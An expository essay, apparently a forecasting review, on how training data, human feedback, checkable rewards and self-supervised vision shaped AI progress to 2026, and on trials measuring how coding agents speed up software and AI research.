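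This is an inference from scaling laws, not a measured result. The closest evidence is the ImageNet work of 2020, in which pretraining more than doubled accuracy with 1% of the labels and fell slightly short of supervised training with all of them. Those comparisons varied the number of labels but kept the network size fixed. Measuring how labels limit the use of compute would require varying labels and compute together.

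## 2022 to 2026: the limits of pretraining on unlabelled data

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often didn't do what its user wanted. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. A web page might plausibly continue that way, but the response was useless as an answer. People still had to show the model which kind of continuation they wanted, and developers had to find enough training text.

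### How few labels an assistant needed

In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with the usual next-word loss.
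2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The assistant answered 31,000 further prompts without human help. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to the version from step 1.

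The reward model gives every response a number r. For a pair in which people preferred response w to response l, its loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Ranking uses people's time well, because putting nine responses in order gives 36 such comparisons.

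Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Irpan, citing this result, gives the smaller model's size as 1.5 billion, which was the size of GPT-2. He also meant the version after step 1 alone, while the headline comparison uses the version after all three steps.

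If each of the 46,000 prompts that people worked on took 15 minutes, one person would have needed about six years of full-time work to do them all. The final training of the largest model took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. The choice of labels mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections mostly contained tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something.

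Training on the labels also helped with tasks that hardly appeared in them. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code. But a preference for the small model's answers doesn't mean it had learned as much as the large one. Pretraining had already supplied its abilities, and fine-tuning mostly changed which of them a user could reach with a plain request.

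### How much text there is

Labels were therefore a small cost by 2022, and attention turned to the supply of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up the high-quality text by 2024. In a revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the most likely date to 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of web text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion. They then adjust for quality and repetition, since only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully be trained on the same text several times. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value,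 the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. This is their central estimate, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years (ln 30 / ln 2.4). Developers are estimated to use all the available text between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

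The adjustments for data quality and repetition had both changed since 2022. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock of data fivefold. They had also found that repeating data does less harm than expected, which raised the estimate another two to five times. The forecast moved by four years in two years, so its error bars should be wide.

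Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, uses roughly the same estimate of the stock of public human text and still expects the largest training runs to exhaust it before 2030. It doesn't expect data as a whole to run out, because images and video might increase the stock tenfold and models can generate text themselves. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, but the volume of that text matters less than whether a model can learn anything new from it.

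Running out of unlabelled data also wouldn't stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models on a fixed dataset could improve them as much as using up to 100 times more compute with enough data. After that, the gains would level off because the data is fixed, just as a fixed supply of labels would have limited supervised learning.

### Getting more from the same text

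According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and web text about 3% a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the data. Several groups have therefore limited models to small datasets and looked for ways to make better use of the data.

The simplest way is to read it again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare models that reread their data with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens twice and does as well as one that read 1.9 billion different tokens once. The repeated tokens were then worth 0.9 of fresh ones. In their experiments, a second reading was worth 0.87 to 1.02. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

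2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

readings, where D is the total number of tokens read and N is the number of parameters. That is 5.5 readings at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Five and a half readings at half value multiply the dataset by 1 + 0.5 × 4.5, or about 3.3. This agrees well with the allowance for repetition in the stock estimate, so a forecaster shouldn't count it a second time.

Too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that in its simplest form is

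P × R × N/U

where R is the number of extra readings, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer readings of the same text. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the plain Chinchilla formula recommends a model of 700 million parameters and ten readings. A fuller version of the new formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three readings. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model's loss was 2.88 and the smaller one's 3.02. They also found that much stronger weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

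Kim and colleagues studied pretraining with limited data and unlimited compute. They trained on 200 million tokens, used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result, even with unlimited compute. Running eight models takes more compute than running one, but a single model trained to imitate the average of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

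Adding synthetic text, written by a model, is another way to stretch a dataset. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each web page up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the training data had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Lengthening each page instead, by inserting explanations of how one passage leads to the next, raised the figure to 1.80. The model that wrote the synthetic text had 8 billion parameters and had itself trained on trillions of tokens, so the model trained on that text may have gained some knowledge from outside its own 200-million-token dataset.

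A larger comparison suggests that the model doing the rewriting need not be so capable. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on half web text and half rewrites, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Rewriting pages as maths problems with worked solutions gave an average score of 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset. Using a rewriting model with 27 billion parameters gave no better results than using one with a billion. But most of the older styles of rewriting, including summaries and encyclopedia articles, were no better than the web text. The formats that worked closely resemble test questions, so part of the gain may be practice for the tests.

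Specialist data is even scarcer than general text. Developers usually train on it last, during fine-tuning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed ordinary web text back in at that stage and found that the model got better at the specialist task as well as retaining more of its earlier training. They repeated this with an 8-billion-parameter model, which became 4.5% better at navigating websites and 2% better at answering questions in Basque.

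| Method | Data in the experiment | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and averaged models (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times |
| Rewritten pages (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.48 times |
| Pages with inserted explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.80 times |
| Web text mixed into fine-tuning (Kotha and Liang) | 4 million specialist tokens | 1.09 to 1.87 times |

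Two hundred million tokens is only a 50,000th of what the largest models were trained on in 2024, and nobody has published a test of the fivefold gain near that larger scale. Even if the gain holds there, it would come only once. Epoch AI estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, so a 5.17-fold saving would postpone the shortage by about 1.7 years.

### Rewards that a program can check

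Since 2024 developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on pretrained models. Irpan used to tell critics of reinforcement learning that nobody should expect it to work well from scratch, and that in the long run people would apply it to models trained by other means. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released the following January, were trained this way. A pretrained model writes out its reasoning on a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

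DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. It then gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning habits that emerge during this training without anyone programming them. R1-Zero, which had no human demonstrations after pretraining, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong school students.

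The formula also shows why pretraining has to come first. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is only 0.16%. Pretraining on text written by people makes success frequent enough for the model to learn from rewards.

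### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes those learned in pretraining reliable. The answer affects forecasts, because in the second case a shortage of text would eventually limit this training too.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest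 AIME problems it solved, they found at least one sound attempt for five of the six problems they could judge. They concluded that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs, however, widened that range.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the change more precisely. They ran an original model and its trained counterpart side by side on 120 AIME problems. The original model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

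| Who writes the answer | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Changing one token in 25 recovered 90.5% of the gain. That seems to favour the view that the original model already had the ability. But it couldn't find those tokens by itself. Making it favour its own most likely answers didn't help on these problems, and neither did inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to choose differently at a few points.

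*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by getting better at simple steps, because it can then join them into chains of reasoning that it could not complete before. For a problem that takes ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.6% to 60%. Whether this is a new ability or an old one made reliable is mostly a matter of definition.

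A forecast of useful work depends mostly on reliability, because someone who asks for a tax return can't choose the right one out of 256. The result from Yue and colleagues is more worrying for the long run, since it suggests a ceiling. However, they tested openly available models with fairly short training, and expected that longer training and tasks with many steps might raise it.

### The people behind the rewards

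A checking program means that a person doesn't have to judge each answer, but someone still has to supply the problem and the check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes exact checks, such as unit tests and proof checkers, from learned judges. It also describes combinations of the two, in which a program runs the tests and a model then assesses the style or safety of the result. Most office work has no exact check. To train a model to handle invoices, a developer needs an environment (a working copy of the software with realistic records) and a grader that checks whether the resulting accounts are correct. Experts have to write down what a good result looks like.

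The companies that sell such data now earn large revenues. Irpan had noticed the demand by January 2024, when Adobe was advertising for 500 to 1,000 photographs of bananas in real-life situations. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable.

Each of these labels supports much more training than a label did in 2015. *AI in 2030* estimates that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Writing 50 million tokens from scratch at 500 words an hour would take one person about 40 years of full-time work, which a large company can afford. The method is more limited in the range of subjects it covers, because mathematics and programming already had large collections of solved and checked problems, while for many other jobs somebody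 must first build the training environment.

Irpan's 2020 argument still holds in a weaker form. Larger models don't need the proportional increase in labels that he originally worried about, but each new kind of work may need its own labels. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how many kinds of work there are and how far training on one carries over to others.

### Images, video and robots

Irpan's main doubt in 2020 was whether language was a special case, because image methods such as SimCLR and BYOL had a much narrower range than GPT-3. The best-known tests of this are two 2025 systems from Meta.

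DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. It learns in much the same way as BYOL. Its main rivals are text-supervised models such as Google's SigLIP 2, which learn to match pictures with their captions.

V-JEPA 2, a neural network, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts vectors that describe those parts rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves.

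In the comparisons below, the pretrained network stays fixed and a small added part learns the task from labels:

| Test | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | DINOv3, 88.4% | SigLIP 2, 89.1% |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene (ADE20K) | DINOv3, 55.9 | SigLIP 2, 42.7 |
| Recognising actions from motion (Something-Something v2) | V-JEPA 2, 77.3% | InternVideo2, 69.7% |
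| Recognising everyday activities (Kinetics-400) | V-JEPA 2, 87.3% | InternVideo2, 89.4% |

Captions help most when the task is to name something. Networks trained without text do much better on tasks that depend on shape, position or movement, which captions rarely describe. Fan, Tong and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) by training both kinds of network on the same two billion images. At 7 billion parameters, the network trained without captions did as well as the one trained with them at processing images for a language model that answers questions about pictures. A larger supply of unlabelled images, which had hardly helped in 2020, was clearly helping by 2025.

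People still choose the data. Meta picked DINOv3's images from a pool of about 17 billion, partly by their similarity to existing research collections.

Robots are a harder test. After training on internet video, V-JEPA 2 used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to learn how a robot arm's movements change the scene. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the goal and about 16 seconds to plan each movement. Irpan wrote in 2024 that robot learning was drifting towards imitation because it is easier to work with and makes better use of compute. π0, one of the better-known robot models, learned from about 10,000 hours of demonstrations in which people controlled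 the robots.

Unlike GPT-3, none of these systems takes on a new task from a written request. Video generators come closer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for tasks it had not been trained to do, such as solving a small maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. But Veo learns from videos with written descriptions, so it still depends on language to let users specify a task.

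Irpan was therefore too cautious about learning without labels, which works for images and video, but he was partly right about language. Models can learn to perceive and predict from other kinds of data, though so far most models that can do a wide range of tasks have also learned from text.

### LeCun and Sutskever on text

LeCun, who led the research programme behind V-JEPA before he left Meta to found a company, thinks that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text a large language model is trained on. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text. He concludes that most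 of what people know comes from observing the world.

Bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because one second of vision is nearly the same as the next. Children born blind also develop normal intelligence with a small fraction of that data. The argument is a good reason to expect video to help, which V-JEPA 2's results support, but a weaker reason to think that text plus other training must fail.

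His other argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the original model, but were right almost twice as often. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the original, and it often went back to check its work at those points.

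Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the strongest believers in learning by prediction, so his doubts mattered. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining in its current form would end, because compute was growing but data was not, since "we have but one internet". A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was moving from years of scaling to years of research, and that models still generalise far worse than people do.

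He soon seemed to be right. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 was a disappointment, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analyst at Epoch AI who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If it had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations.

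That shows where OpenAI expected the best return in 2025, but it doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of its leaders, credited better pretraining and better training afterwards, and described the step from Gemini 2.5 as one of the largest his team had seen. He gave no breakdown, so the gain could have come from more compute, better data or better methods. Still, the gain counts against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit by 2024. The experiments with fixed data suggest the same, since at least small models can get several times more out of existing text.

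Sutskever's point about generalisation is harder to answer. Someone who reads for two hours a day for 60 years gets through about 800 million tokens. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens is about 12,000 times larger, and a fivefold improvement in data efficiency would still leave a gap of about 2,400 times.

### Sutton and Patel on experience

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard argument for scaling, but he doesn't think language models are an example of it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen if they act. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because it changes nothing in the world, and without a goal there is no standard for a right action. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake systems trained on human text.

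Training on checkable tasks gives a model a goal and a result to learn from, so the field has moved towards Sutton's view. It still builds on human text, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from under GRPO. Sutton's objection still applies after training ends. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from the results of its work.

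This was Patel's main argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten, but the bigger problem was that the models never improved. A human editor notices what worked and gets better over six months, while a model loses what it has learned when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes.

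Two researchers at Anthropic had told Patel that even if progress in algorithms stopped, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar job to automate them all within five years. Patel answered that less than a quarter of those jobs would be automated. He wrote that his editors would never have become good if he had needed to build a separate training environment for every part of their work. He also doubted that models would soon be reliable at using a computer, because the internet has plenty of text but no comparable record of people using software.

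The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people probably learn at work through something much like reinforcement learning, noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. On this view, models have the right mechanism but judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. These are differences of degree, and models were improving on both. Greenblatt also thought that something other than poor learning on the job was holding models back at most useful tasks. Another commenter expected companies to approximate continual learning by fine-tuning a model every week, and later every day, on records of its recent work.

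Experiments since then support parts of both positions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated training on a small set of worked examples can teach a model more than a single pass over a larger set. In one comparison, 200 examples were enough. That makes frequent fine-tuning on a few records more plausible. But the model also forgot some of its general knowledge, which mostly doesn't happen to a person learning a new job.

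A model may not need to learn as efficiently as a person, because every copy can use what one copy learns. A company could train a model on thousands of times more accountancy examples than any accountant ever sees and still make a profit. This works for jobs that are similar from one office to the next, but less well for knowledge specific to a single workplace, such as what Patel's audience likes, because there are only ever a few examples to learn from. Irpan's definition of AGI covers almost all economically valuable work, so whether better pretraining and more environments are enough could depend on how much of that work requires such knowledge.

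## 2021 to 2026: AI systems as research tools

In 2020 Irpan guessed that coding twice as fast would give about 1.5 times as much research output, depending on how often writing code was the bottleneck. Hardly any researchers used AI to write code then. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, and the code-hosting company GitHub built it into Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. By 2026 researchers at the large laboratories were using agents, in which a model edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes the task.

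### How much research faster coding buys

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part takes. If the part takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes S times as fast, where

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

This is now called Amdahl's law. Irpan's guess corresponds to s = 2 and S = 1.5, which gives 1 − p/2 = 2/3. So p = 2/3, which means coding must take up two thirds of a researcher's time.

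| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding four times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| Half | 1.33 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| Two thirds | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |

Even with Irpan's generous estimate of coding's share of the work, a perfect coding tool would only triple output. Cotra's argument that automating AI research would soon lead to automating everything else therefore depends on systems that do much more than write code.

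The gain can be smaller still when experiments have to wait for computers. Suppose a researcher takes 20 hours to code each experiment, which then runs for 30 hours on the only machine available. If the researcher needs each result before coding the next experiment, a cycle takes 50 hours. Doubling the coding speed cuts it to 40 hours, which gives 1.25 times as many experiments. If the researcher can code the next experiment while the current one runs, the machine is already busy all the time, and faster coding gives no extra experiments.

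The researcher could still run smaller experiments, make the code run faster, or choose experiments better. The drawback of smaller experiments is that some of the most valuable changes, such as the move from the LSTM to the transformer, help far less in small models.

### Trials of coding assistants

In a 2023 trial of Copilot, Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them the assistant. Those with Copilot took 56% less time on average, 71 minutes instead of 161. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that the task is unlike most software work, and that the model had probably seen much similar code in training. The paper also cites studies of programmers' everyday work, which found 14% to 51% more output. Those studies counted lines of code, saved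 changes or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. An assistant can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects for their own trial, run by METR. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were already listed, AI could not affect which ones they counted. When they could use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

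| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). They misjudged AI's effect even though their general sense of time was reasonable, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

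Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and checking its output. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where an assistant can help least.

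Most research code differs from the code in the trial. Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, described a very different use of the coding assistant Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). When he wants to try a one-off experiment in an unfamiliar part of the code, Codex reads the relevant internal discussions, collects useful changes from colleagues' experiments, sets up the run and chooses many of its settings. This saves him days of learning his way around the code, which the developers in the trial hardly needed to do.

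In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, which included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit.

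The trial required developers to do half their tasks without AI, which many were no longer willing to do. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer withholds the long task, the trial will measure no benefit.

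METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR believes that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks, which would make its research somewhat artificial again, as the Copilot trial was.

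### What engineers report and what they merge

Without good trials, most of the evidence from 2026 comes from surveys and work records. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% productivity boost, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later figure of about fourfold, from the document Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and calls it very likely an overestimate. If engineers still overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as in METR's first trial, the fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold and the 50% gain would disappear. Nobody has shown that the error stayed the same as the tools improved, so these corrected figures only illustrate how unreliable self-reports can be.

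Epoch AI looked for signs of faster work in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, now a coding agent. It analysed the days on which 41 core contributors worked on changes that were later accepted into the codebase. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It added up these hours for each contributor on each day. A total above 24 hours means more work than one person could do by hand in a day.

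| Quarter | Working days analysed | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7% to 5.8%) |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.8%) |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5% to 2.0%) |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1% to 6.5%) |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8% to 9.9%) |

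The headline rise is from 2% to 8%, but the 2% represents only two days out of 101. The rest of 2025 gives a more reliable starting figure of about 1%, so the increase may have been larger. Its timing also fits the spread of better agents around the turn of the year.

The estimated hours are much less certain than the trend. On a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so whether a day passes the 24-hour mark can depend on which model's estimate is used. Epoch AI also treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. Codex is a software product, so faster work on it is not a direct measure of faster research.

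Counts of merged code have a similar weakness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an eightfold rise in lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which is twice the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. According to the online publication Every, the number of pull requests reaching one OpenAI infrastructure team grew five- to tenfold in a year, and a meaningful share of the code came from non-technical staff. Engineers used to read code and decide whether it was good enough before it was merged. Another OpenAI team now lets agents do almost all the reviewing as well as the writing, so its code can be merged without that check.

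The extra code can also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes work records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but the time spent on review, the bugs per developer and the incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. This is an example of Amdahl's law, because when code takes less time to write, checking it takes up a larger share of the total time.

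### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how researchers, rather than programmers in general, use these tools. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the people in OpenAI's research organisation. Until June, the people had worked more hours in total than the agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day for agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000.

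Willison notes that the median figure was near zero in February and around $150 in June, then rose steeply from late July. He guesses that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model quickly led to much heavier use in research, which is one step a self-reinforcing process needs. But hours and dollars measure how much work researchers give to agents, including work on bad ideas.

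The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring research. It reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Researchers also post fewer questions to a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting that used to interrupt people's work.

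People still direct the work. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects overall progress to speed up less than the production of code and experiments, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

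### Agents that improve training

Some AI systems already make discoveries that are used directly in training other models. Google DeepMind introduced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it, and Gemini models propose changes to the code. An evaluator runs each version, and those that score well become the starting points for further changes.

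AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made one FlashAttention routine up to 32.5% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1% saving brings a forecast forward by about a day and a half. Saving engineers' time may matter more, since Google DeepMind reported that optimizing such routines took days instead of months.

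Agents have also found better ways to train small models, including those behind two of the nanochat records. AutoData, a system from Meng and colleagues, uses agents to choose the training text. It writes a program that selects about 2.6% of the documents in a large web collection, trains small models on a sample of them, and uses the resulting scores to improve the program. Each step takes four ten-minute runs, each on one chip, so a search of 200 steps takes about 133 chip-hours.

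The agent's best program mixes randomly chosen documents with others that score well on length, variety and readability. On the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the program scored 0.273 on the CORE tests. Random selection scored 0.261, and three selection methods designed by people scored 0.247 to 0.257. Another team had already filtered this collection carefully, which left little for any method to improve. The program's lead over random selection was about the size of the variation between the agent's runs, and on a model with 537 million parameters it scored slightly lower than random selection.

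AlphaEvolve and AutoData both depend on a quick, automatic way to score results. They are good evidence that AI can search through options faster than people can, but in both cases people chose the problem and decided what counted as better.

### Choosing the next experiment

If computing power limits research, the most useful assistant is one that needs fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly in *TasteVal*, using eight unpublished tasks such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results before planning the next one. Every run uses the same coding agent, so a model gets no advantage from being a better programmer.

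Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is

computing time the best expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

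Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The comparison was fairly strict, because it measured the models' average run against the best of at least two experts on each task. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts, most of it for their time.

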